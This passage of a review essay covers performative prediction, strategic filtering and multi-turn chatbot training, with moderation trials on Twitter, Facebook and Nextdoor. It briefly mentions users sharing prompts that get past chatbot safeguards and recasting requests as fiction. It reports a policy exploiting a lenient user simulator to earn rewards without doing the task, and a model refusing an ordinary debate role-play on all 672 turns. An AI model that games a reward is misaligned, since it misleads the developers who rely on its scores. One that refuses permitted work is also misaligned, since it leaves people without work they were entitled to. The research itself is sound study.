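ignoring constants and logarithms. If people don't react, ε is 0 and only the first term remains, which comes from the limited size of each sample. The number *d* describes how widely the near-optimal models are spread, and in the worst case it equals the number of parameters. With *d* = 1, the developer needs 8 times as many deployments to halve the second term's average contribution per deployment. With *d* = 10, the figure is 4,096 times. At one deployment a week, this is practical for a policy with one or two adjustable settings, such as a threshold for warnings and another for removals. It isn't a way to train all the parameters of a language model.

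Developers can learn faster if they know roughly what form the reaction takes. In the strictness example, the reaction is a straight line, so a platform that knew this could measure harmful traffic at two levels of strictness, calculate the slope and go directly to the optimum. Ordinary retraining already produces such measurements, at 0.40 and then 0.32, but it uses only the latest data and discards the comparison. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version, in which developers try a range of models, fit a formula for the reaction and then optimise against the formula. The result can be wrong if the samples are too small or the formula has the wrong shape. In moderation, the effects of an election or a news event between two trials could also be mistaken for a reaction to the policy.

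All of these methods need correct labels for the new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a company can easily see how people's behaviour changes but may need expensive human review to learn the right label. If it had a reliable automatic way to find the label, it wouldn't need the model. The problem is worse when people evade a filter, because a policy that leads them to disguise their insults can appear to deter insults. A longer or larger trial doesn't correct this error.

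### People who write for the filter

The methods above learn the reaction from data. Strategic classification instead derives it from people's interests. Each person starts with true features *x* and can change them to get the greatest benefit under the model, after subtracting the effort or expense of the change. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this is a special case of performative prediction. The optimal model is the best move for a player who goes first and knows that everyone else will respond.

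This approach also ties ε to how easily people can adapt. In the loan simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, the effort a change takes grows with the square of its size. If changes take half the effort, applicants shift their details twice as far and ε doubles. Respelling an insult takes almost no effort, so reactions to a word filter could be very strong.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply the approach to social media. The platform moves first by choosing a filter *f*, which gives each post a score and blocks it if the score is above zero. Each user has a post *x* that they sincerely want to make. A harmful trend, *e*, rewards posts that lean towards it with attention. The user can publish an altered post *z*, but altering it has a cost, which *c* measures. The user's payoff is

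(*z* · *e* if the filter allows *z*, otherwise 0) − *c* × (distance from *x* to *z*)².

Without a filter, the user would publish *x* + *e*/(2*c*), the sincere post plus some exaggeration. Users with a lower *c* exaggerate more. If the filter allows that post, nothing changes. If it allows the sincere post but not the exaggerated one, the user publishes a post exactly at the limit. A user whose sincere post is already over the limit either tones it down to the limit or leaves it unchanged and has it blocked, whichever has the higher payoff.

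For example, suppose posts lie on a line, the trend pushes to the right with strength 1, *c* is 1 and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. A user whose sincere post is at 0.2 would like to publish at 0.7 but settles for 0.5. A user at 0.6 moves slightly left and also publishes at 0.5. A user at 1.5 would lose 1 by moving to 0.5 and gain only 0.5, so they don't move there, and the filter blocks the post.

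Ahmadi and colleagues define social distortion as the squared distance between what people sincerely want to say and what they publish, counted only for users whose sincere post is allowed. For the user at 0.2, the filter cuts distortion from 0.25 to 0.09. To protect free speech, Ahmadi and colleagues cap the share of users whose preferred post, including the exaggeration, the filter would block. The user at 0.2 counts toward this cap because the filter would block their preferred post at 0.7. A filter reduces distortion only for people whose preferred post it blocks, so the two aims conflict by definition. The best filter has many people just on the permitted side of its limit and few far beyond it. In a simple version of the model, making the filter more lenient steadily increases the share of content that stays up, while the reduction in distortion first rises and then falls.

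In their main theorem, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the reduction in distortion and the share of blocked posts measured in a large enough sample of users will both be close to their values in the whole population, for every filter under consideration at once. To halve the permitted error, the platform needs about four times as many users. The number of users needed also grows with the complexity of the filters. It is manageable for a single linear rule but rises very quickly when the platform combines several rules. Even with enough data, finding the best linear filter is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore use an approximate method, which they tested on artificial data with 500 users in each main test.

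This theorem weakens the case for live trials less than it seems to. It lets a platform choose a filter from a static dataset and still account for people's reactions, but only because the model specifies those reactions in advance. The dataset must contain each user's sincere post and their cost of altering it, and the platform must know the trend. Real logs contain only published posts. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest obtaining sincere examples by removing some of the content that breaks the rules, but this doesn't reveal what the remaining users would have written without the trend. The costs are even harder to observe. If the platform assumes *c* is 1 when it is actually 0.5, people will exaggerate twice as much as it expects, and it will misjudge how many of them the filter affects.

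The model also covers a narrow range of user behavior. In the model, moving a post back to the limit really does make it less extreme. In practice, a user who writes a slur with a digit in place of a letter lowers the filter's score without reducing the harm. Ahmadi and colleagues mention this kind of disguise as a motivation for their work, but their formula has no separate measure of harm that could reveal it. The theorem is therefore more useful for limiting exaggeration than for catching evasion.

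### From a population to one conversation

The theory in this section mostly describes many people adapting to a model, whereas in a conversation one person reads one reply and answers it. The basic theory also allows D(θ) to depend on every parameter of the model, though users see only its decisions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people react only to the model's outputs. For a chatbot, those outputs would have to include the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

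Outcome performativity is the special case that most closely matches a single exchange. In it, a prediction affects only the outcome for the person it concerns. For example, a school might give extra help to a student whose predicted chance of graduating is low. The help doesn't change the student's past grades, but it raises their chance of graduating. If developers can learn how the outcome depends on both the person and the prediction, they can work out the best decision for each person separately. A warning fits this pattern if the only outcome of interest is whether the user posts another insult. It no longer fits once the exchange continues, because the user's answer becomes part of what the system must respond to next.

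Developers could instead treat a whole conversation as one item of data. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is then a case of performative prediction, where D(θ) is the set of conversations that policy θ produces. A deployment-level bandit can compare two chatbots without a theory of dialogue, but it gives each policy a single score and doesn't show which reply caused a user to give up or try again.

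Retraining on a chatbot's transcripts has an advantage over using a dataset from before deployment. If the chatbot's flat refusals lead many users to recast their requests as fiction, the new transcripts contain these attempts, and the next model can learn to recognise them. But like other logs, the transcripts don't show whether a different reply, such as a refusal with an explanation, would have led fewer users to do this.

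The theory fits best where people learn slowly and from one another, as when a new spelling spreads through a community or users share a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Even there, it lacks measurements. When Kehrenberg and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026, they knew of no one who had built a distribution map by deploying different models and recording the results. Such a map would cover only the models someone had tried, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an artificial rule for how people react, often the one from strategic classification. Kehrenberg and colleagues also found no solution for cases where people adapt slowly and developers must rely on real data, because finding a good model could take impractically long.

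For moderation, the most useful measurement would be whether extra strictness reduces or increases harmful traffic. From that alone, a platform could tell which way its retrained filter was likely to be wrong.

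## The case for training on whole conversations

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a dangerous dose of a drug. The chatbot refuses, the nurse explains why they need to know, and the chatbot refuses again. The nurse closes the app. The chatbot might have done better to ask a question at first instead of refusing.

According to the third view, ordinary training has to change in two ways for a chatbot to learn this. The reward for a reply has to take into account the rest of the conversation, and the model has to train on conversations that its own replies have shaped.

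### Why recorded histories mislead

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, in which developers take a recorded conversation, treat everything before the last reply as context and train the model only on that reply. But another model wrote the earlier replies. If that model explained its refusals patiently, most of the recorded users stayed calm. A new model that refuses curtly will meet more annoyed users than its training data contained, and it may handle them badly and annoy them further.

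*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how much this can matter. The limit applies to a conversation of *H* turns, numbered from 0, with each turn's reward between −*R*ₘₐₓ and *R*ₘₐₓ. Let εᵢ measure how differently the new policy and the recorded one reply at turn *i* to the same recorded history. It is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over every possible reply, so it is 0 if the policies are identical and 2 if they never give the same reply. Let Δᵢ measure in the same way how much the two policies' histories differ by turn *i*.

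- Both policies start from the same opening messages, so Δ₀ = 0.
- Histories can differ at the next turn because they differed already or because the policies replied differently. Users react in the same way to the same history, so their reactions can't widen the gap. Therefore Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ Δᵢ + εᵢ.
- The average reward at turn *i* differs by at most *R*ₘₐₓ(Δᵢ + εᵢ), which is no more than *R*ₘₐₓ(ε₀ + … + εᵢ).

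Adding this up over the conversation counts ε₀ *H* times, ε₁ *H* − 1 times, and so on. If *J* is a policy's average total reward, then

|*J*(new) − *J*(recorded)| ≤ *R*ₘₐₓ Σ (*H* − *i*)εᵢ.

Suppose εᵢ is 0.02 at every turn, which means the new policy moves 1% of its probability from some replies to others. The limit is then 1.1 *R*ₘₐₓ for 10 turns and 4.2 *R*ₘₐₓ for 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the limit.

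This limit is a worst case, which the gap approaches only if each unusual reply turns the best possible reward into the worst for the rest of the conversation. A wrongful refusal has a somewhat similar effect if the user leaves for good, but not if they rephrase the request. The formula limits change in both directions, so the new policy could also be better than the old one by the same amount.

The rapid growth depends on a reward at every turn. Wang and colleagues gave a reward only at the end in their experiments. The same derivation then gives a limit of *R*ₘₐₓ times the sum of the εᵢ, or 0.2 *R*ₘₐₓ for 10 turns and 0.4 *R*ₘₐₓ for 20. Many conversations are also short. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the conversations in WildChat have five turns or fewer. With a reward at every turn,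 the limit for five turns is 0.3 *R*ₘₐₓ. The problem could be much larger on a social platform, where the "conversation" may be months of posts and penalties.

### Two futures from one history

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, makes both changes to ordinary training. It works as follows:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies at that turn and continues each conversation to the end.
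3. A reward model scores both complete conversations. They share everything before the two replies, so on average the difference in score equals the difference in the replies' long-term value.
4. Training shifts the policy towards the better reply, by an amount that depends on the difference.
5. The updated policy produces new conversations, and the process repeats.

Step 4 is a regression. For each of the two replies, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It then fits the gap between the two logarithms to η times the difference in the conversations' scores, where η sets the size of the update. If the conversations score 3 and 1 and η is 0.5, the target gap is 1, so the odds of choosing the first reply over the second should rise by a factor of about 2.7. Because the regression uses differences, developers don't have to train a second network to estimate how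 well each conversation is going.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a larger Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model with the original in 500 five-turn test dialogues. Three of the alternative methods used the same kind of regression but left out one or both changes.

| Histories in training | What the reward covers | Wins at turn 1 | Wins at turn 5 | Average over 5 turns |
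|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last reply | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own | Last reply | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own (REFUEL) | Rest of the conversation | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The ordinary method was best at the first turn, but by the fifth it did slightly worse than the untrained model. Each change added nearly 3 points to the average, and together they added 5. But at the fifth turn, a model that practised on its own histories and was rewarded only for the last reply did almost as well as REFUEL. This supports the second view as much as the third, because much of the benefit in later turns came from fresh data rather than a longer-term reward.

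In another test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on a dataset from Anthropic, and the best rival won 80.2%. On a second dataset, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. Because the user couldn't reword a request or leave, these gains come only from the model handling its own earlier replies better.

### Judging complete conversations

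Lang and colleagues object to rating single turns and compare complete conversations instead. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one a rater would choose. The value of a reply is the probability that a rater would choose a conversation continuing from it over a complete conversation by the same policy. Training makes high-value replies more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its initial version.

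The policy therefore always competes with itself. Lang and colleagues proved that an exact version of the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no alternative can beat more than half the time once the penalty is counted. The proof doesn't need the usual assumption that a single score per conversation explains every preference.

They tested a practical version on simulated lessons. One model played a teacher, and another played a student with a preferred way of learning that the teacher had to discover. With 770 million parameters, the best multi-turn method beat a standard single-turn one in 72% of comparisons, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. A multi-turn method that used an ordinary reward model won only 55%, so most of the small model's gain came from replacing scores with direct comparisons, not from training on whole conversations. With 3 billion parameters,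 the multi-turn method with the ordinary reward model won 82%, which is much better evidence for training on whole conversations.

Another single-turn method rated each pair of replies by continuing both conversations to the end. It still lost to the best multi-turn method, by 63% to 37% with a different judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that these ratings become biased as the policy changes, because a reply that used to lead to a good lesson may not once the teacher's later replies are different.

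### Looking a few turns ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) calculates a reward for each candidate reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward combines success at the task with a judge's rating of the experience, minus a penalty for length. Simulating two turns ahead offered a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

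Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks and compared it with the same model prompted to ask more questions. In document editing, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The share of programming problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. They report an average relative gain of 18.5%. A judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, but the training also rewarded interactivity.

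The researchers then asked 201 people to write documents with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while CollabLLM's rose.

The training also led CollabLLM to request clarification when it wasn't needed. On a separate set of questions, its rate of clarification requests rose from 16% to 53% in ambiguous cases, and from about 10% to 28% in clear ones. A moderation system with similar training might ask the nurse for context before refusing, but might also question many users whose meaning was plain.

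### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods train with simulated users, partly because of cost. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 per conversation, which would be expensive at the scale of training. REFUEL also has to continue the same conversation in two ways, and a real person would remember the first continuation while writing the second.

A simulator brings its own error. Wang and colleagues write δᵢ for the difference between the reactions of real and simulated users at turn *i*, averaged over the conversations that real users would have with the policy. By the same steps as before, the policy's average total reward with real users differs from its total with simulated ones by at most

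*R*ₘₐₓ Σ (*H* − *i*)δᵢ.

Training with a simulator therefore replaces the errors from recorded histories with the simulator's own, which helps if the simulator's errors are less serious. Even one error in how simulated users react can reverse a decision. In the earlier choice between blocking and warning, warning was better when half of the blocked users reworded successfully. If only a fifth of the simulated blocked users did so, the policy would learn to block.

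Simulators that agree too readily are a particular danger. According to Wang and colleagues, a model that is only prompted to play a user often accepts wrong answers or reveals the right answer too early. A policy can learn to exploit this and earn rewards in training without doing the task well.

Their remedy is to fit the simulator to recorded conversations before training the policy. The simulator sees the task, the correct answer and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the user's next message. They compared four versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model:

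| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a fitted simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator improved the model at maths but made it worse at editing than it had been before training. The editing reward depended on the final document, not the simulator's approval, so leaked text is a more likely cause than flattery, though the experiment doesn't separate the two. Fitting the simulator reversed this decline, but it improved editing by only 0.8 over recorded histories, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The gain in maths was 6.5 points, with 4.3 from the prompted simulator and another 2.2 from fitting it.

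Wang and colleagues describe the fitting data as human, but their appendix shows that a large language model, Qwen3-235B, played the users in it. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. The experiment therefore supports the principle that a simulator should resemble the users a policy will meet, but it doesn't show that this simulator resembles people. The comparison with CollabLLM, which scored 33.1 and 82.3%, is also less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues trained that model on fixed conversations, although CollabLLM has versions trained interactively.

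Suh and colleagues ran the test with people that is missing here. They trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. In the study, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. The one trained with the prompted simulator won 51%, which is no clear improvement.

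With the role-playing simulator, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fitted simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Testing each assistant only with the simulator it trained with would have hidden this difference. A larger simulator model produced better assistants when it was fitted to real messages, but not when it was only prompted.

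Training with a prompted simulator did improve people's experience in CollabLLM, on similar writing tasks. The two studies used different models and rewards, and Wu and colleagues directly rewarded brevity and engagement, so their gain may come more from the reward than from the simulated user. Neither study included a human comparison between its assistant and one trained to give the best single reply. Their results show that training with simulated conversations can help, but not that it works better with people than the message-level approach.

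### Short-term and long-term choices at separate levels

A developer can also use long-term results without simulating every turn. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, divide the decisions between two policies. The lower policy chooses individual replies or rankings and learns from plentiful short-term feedback. The upper policy chooses a setting for the lower one and learns from scarce long-term feedback, such as whether users return. They give the strictness of a spam filter as one possible setting.

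In moderation, the lower policy could learn from labelled messages how to act at several levels of strictness. The upper policy would choose a level for each group of users and receive a reward based on, say, their violations over the following month. Because the upper policy would compare only a few options, it would need far less monthly data than a policy that learned everything from monthly results. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, Rastogi and colleagues learn 49 from short-term data and one from long-term data, which reduces the long-term data needed by about 98%.

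They tested this on conversations in which the upper policy set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for different types of user, such as a child or an expert. One language model played the user for five turns, and another judged whether the user would be satisfied overall. Choosing the balance for each type of user gave better results than any fixed balance. Policies that optimized each reply separately did worse over the whole conversation, because some replies were acceptable alone but harmful together. Tests of single safe completions could miss this weakness.

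The method requires fewer resources than full multi-turn training but is more limited. If every lower policy refuses without explanation, the upper policy can't learn that explanations work better. Both levels are also bandits, so although the long-term reward can reflect how a user reacted to this month's strictness, the upper policy doesn't plan for how that reaction will change next month's messages.

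### Who played the user

| Study | User in training | People in the test | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | None | General chat and reasoning |
| Lang and colleagues | Fine-tuned T5 models | None | Teaching, selling cars |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 201 | Writing |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | None | Editing, maths |
| Suh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 283 | Writing |
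| Rastogi and colleagues | Language models and other simulations | None | Chat, recommendations |

None of these experiments involved moderation. The closest one balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, but nobody in it received a warning or had a message removed. In most of the tasks, the system was also meant to produce what the user wanted, such as a good document or a correct answer. A user who wants to post an insult has the opposite aim to the moderator's, and may have good reason to hide it.

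The car-selling task is an exception, since the dealer earns more when the customer pays more. It also shows that a reward for the whole conversation can favour the system at the user's expense.

### Simulating people who have been refused or warned

No published test appears to compare real and simulated users after a warning or a removal. The closest, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user said, with some of the challenges being refusals. Huang had several models write the user's next message in each conversation and compared the results with what the real users wrote. A language model judged whether each message pushed back, meaning that the user disputed the reply or insisted on their position.

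| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

For training, the difference between the columns matters more than their levels. If a simulator pushes back too often by the same amount after every reply, the error cancels out when a policy compares two replies. Luna's error doesn't cancel, so a policy trained with Luna could learn that challenging a user causes no extra resistance. With Opus, the difference is 20 points, compared with 12 for real users, so a policy might learn to challenge users slightly too rarely.

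These figures are less certain than they look. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, and when two other models judged the messages, one of them found almost no difference between Luna and real users. Luna also sometimes insisted on a request by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood, which the original judge didn't count as pushback. Counting about half of those messages as pushback would narrow the gap but not close it.

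Luna's reactions depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. Training a chatbot with such a simulator might teach it that people accept any justified refusal, although real people object to justified refusals nearly as often as to mistaken ones. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies didn't make it more sensitive to being challenged. Telling it to use only what the user seemed to know did make it more sensitive, but it still disputed challenges it judged wrong.

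Simulators are also poor at imitating users who leave. Huang found that they rarely ended a conversation, whereas real users left more often after a challenge. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports a similar problem in 374 sales conversations. The simulator closely matched the customers who eventually bought something, but where a real customer said they were busy, it asked about the price. A moderation policy trained with users like these would learn that no amount of strictness drives anyone away.

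*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

Training a simulator on real messages improves its style more than its timing of complaints. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on WildChat to rate each assistant reply privately before answering it. Their largest simulator wrote much more like real users than the same model with only a prompt, scoring 0.85 against 0.51 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. But it was no better at predicting when users would criticise the assistant, scoring 70 out of 100 against the prompted model's 72.

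Naous and colleagues also trained only on conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had classed as non-toxic. That makes sense for an assistant that helps with writing or code, but it excludes many of the people a moderation system would act on.

Prompting a model to play those people may not work either. In one test for *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was asked to play a participant in an ordinary debate and refused on all 672 turns. The software replaced each refusal with a fixed sentence and recorded a reward of zero, so every assistant under test appeared to have failed. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted an identical prompt. Developers who need simulated users to send threats or slurs, and then react realistically to a warning, will probably meet more such refusals.

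## Do people behave differently after being moderated?

Several platforms and researchers have measured how real people react to moderation by treating similar users differently and comparing what they did next. In some of these experiments, the person who wrote a message knew that the platform had acted. Others changed only what people saw, without telling them. Knowing about the moderation seems to affect how people behave, but it doesn't explain all the results.

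### When the author knows

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a prompt that Twitter tested in early 2021. It appeared just before a user posted an offensive reply. When someone pressed "Reply", a classifier scored the text. If the score was high enough, Twitter showed the author the text again and let them post, edit or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day. Over six weeks, 219,052 people wrote at least one reply that qualified for a prompt. Twitter randomly assigned half of them to see the prompts and let the other half post as usual.

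The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged people from taking part. The prompt usually had no immediate effect, as people sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

Many of the revisions changed little. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 had become less offensive, because the user had removed a swear word or an insult. In 23, the offensive part was unchanged, and in another 27, the user had only abbreviated or disguised the offensive word. Most of the rest replaced one insult with another, and three added a new one. Outside annotators judged a larger sample of revised replies and considered 34% inoffensive.

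The prompts also affected what people wrote later. The table shows how many people in each group wrote a given number of qualifying replies during the trial.

| Qualifying replies written | Without prompts | With prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 109,446 | 109,394 | 0% |
| At least 2 | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
| At least 3 | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| At least 4 | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
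| At least 5 | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

(In their discussion, Katsaros and colleagues put the last difference at 20%, but their counts give 12.9%.) These replies include ones that people wrote but didn't send, so the decline is in addition to the cancellations and revisions.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this later change contributed. The prompted group saw about 213,000 prompts. If people cancelled 9% of those replies and made another 7% inoffensive, the prompts directly prevented about 34,000 offensive replies. The group also wrote about 13,000 fewer qualifying replies after the first one. The total of 47,000 is close to the actual difference between the groups, about 44,000 offensive replies. A message-level bandit would count only the direct part, roughly three quarters of the benefit. This split is approximate because the margin of error for the actual difference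 runs from about 28,000 to 60,000.

The effect weakened with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Persistent offenders seeing more prompts doesn't fully explain this decline, because people who went on to see five or more reacted to their first prompt much like people who saw only one, and then became less responsive. The growing differences in the table are consistent with a weakening effect because they accumulate from one row to the next. The prompted group was about 4% less likely to write a third qualifying reply after writing two, but less than 2% less likely to write a fifth after writing four.

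A short trial of a new prompt can therefore make it look better than it will be once people are used to it. The earlier strictness example had the opposite error, because a one-week trial made a good policy look bad. Twitter's trial can't show how far the effect would have faded after six weeks. It also gives little evidence of how most users respond to repeated prompts, since 63% of users wrote only one qualifying reply.

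Another weakness is that the same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so users who learned to disguise swear words with asterisks might be counted as having improved. Other people's replies provide a partial check. Of the responses to prompted users' qualifying tweets, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the other group. The difference is small but statistically significant, and disguised swearing alone would be unlikely to produce it. Twitter funded the study and employed all three researchers.

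Facebook's system acts after a user posts a comment. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so people saw it only if they chose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the author a warning.

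Leaving some threats online for an experiment could harm people, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. Facebook is much more likely to delete a comment that scores just above its deletion threshold than one that scores just below, even though the two are almost the same. If commenters' later behaviour also changes abruptly at that threshold, the deletion is the likely cause.

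The threshold doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted. Facebook may delete a low-scoring comment after a user reports it, and other systems may exempt a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. Suppose, with invented figures, that this probability rises from 20% to 70%, and that people whose comments scored just above the threshold later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those whose comments scored just below it. Crossing the threshold changed whether a comment was deleted in only half of cases, so the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

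For people with no recent violations, the real estimate was also a reduction of 0.12 violations over the following week. People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations, so deletion cut the number by about half. It also reduced the number of comments by 4.6, from an average of 13, so part of the improvement came from people saying less. Over four weeks, the reduction in violations was 0.19, while the reduction in comments had shrunk to 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on commenting.

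The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than this suggests. The figures are running totals, so 0.12 of the 0.19 drop in violations came in the first week. The margins of error are wide enough that the other three weeks may have added almost nothing. Still, the early drop didn't reverse, as it would have if people had only paused before returning to their old behaviour. People with an earlier violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer violations over four weeks.

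Deletion had a larger effect on the conversation around the comment. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion prevented 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Most of this reduction came from other people, since it was still 0.88 with the original author excluded. The threads also had 13 fewer comments than the usual 28. In longer threads, the researchers found no significant effect.

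These numbers affect whether it makes sense to judge each message separately. Few people see a comment that Facebook has deleted or hidden, so the choice between the two is close, and later effects can decide it. In a short thread, a reward that ignores what happens after the decision would leave out nearly one further violation that each deletion prevents, which would make the policy too lenient. But Facebook counts only the violations it catches, so some of the apparent compliance may be users evading detection.

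### When the author doesn't know

Hiding comments on Facebook had no significant effect on violations or on commenting. The one-week estimate for hiding used more than four times as many users as the estimate for deletion, and its margin of error ran from 0.01 fewer violations to 0.03 more. An effect close to the 0.12 found for deletion would have been obvious.

Grüning and Katsaros think deletion and hiding have different effects because Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments, while people whose comments are hidden don't know it happened. The Facebook data can't confirm this, because hiding also begins at a lower score, where comments are milder. Hiding might have had a stronger effect at a higher threshold. Facebook already hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so the study's deletion estimate compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing.

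Two Nextdoor trials, each with 100,000 members, provide more evidence on hiding. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments from half of the members, but only after someone had reported the comment and a model had predicted that moderators would remove it. By then many people had read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, begun in November 2023, a software filter scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared. The half of members with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts and about 70% fewer offensive comments.

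Even the stronger filter had almost no other measurable effect. Over 60 days, members visited as often as before and read and wrote as much, which is good news for platforms worried about losing users. They also posted no less offensive content themselves.

One of the second trial's 13 other measures did change. The average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would appear in about one test in 200, but across 13 separate tests there is about a 6% chance of at least one such result. Even if the difference is real, people may not have changed their behaviour, because the filter removes the most toxic comments and so should lower the average even if people read the same way as before.

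These trials show how people behave when they see less offensive content from others, but they can't show whether hiding a person's posts changes how that person behaves. Nextdoor hid offensive posts from viewers in a randomly assigned test group and left them visible to viewers in the control group, whichever group a post's author belonged to. Authors in both groups therefore lost a similar share of their audience. If some of them noticed that they were getting fewer replies and changed their tone, comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

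The filter also had little to hide. Before it was introduced, only about one in 1,700 of the posts and one in 400 of the comments that members viewed in the second trial were offensive, perhaps partly because Nextdoor requires real names and home addresses. Members also wrote very few offensive comments themselves, so a change would have been hard to detect. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the trial would have missed any change smaller than about a third, so a 6% reduction like the one on Twitter could easily have gone undetected.

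Grüning and Katsaros also compared the statistical evidence for and against an effect, and found more evidence against one on nearly every measure. However, they used random samples of only 1,000 members, and they got the same result for views of offensive comments, which fell sharply in the full data. The comparison therefore adds little support to the other null results.

### When the whole feed changes

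Other experiments have changed what people see much more than Nextdoor did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without telling them. Over the next six weeks, it hid 7% of what they would have seen.

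The average toxicity of the posts and comments that people in this group wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything of theirs. This contradicts the idea that people change only in response to interventions they notice. The result may differ from Nextdoor's because removing one item in 14 changes a feed far more than removing one post in 1,700. People may also have had fewer insults to answer. But the experiment was small, and people who agree to install tracking software on a desktop computer may not be typical.

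Hiding toxic content also made the platforms less engaging. The group spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more time on other sites where the extension hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments.

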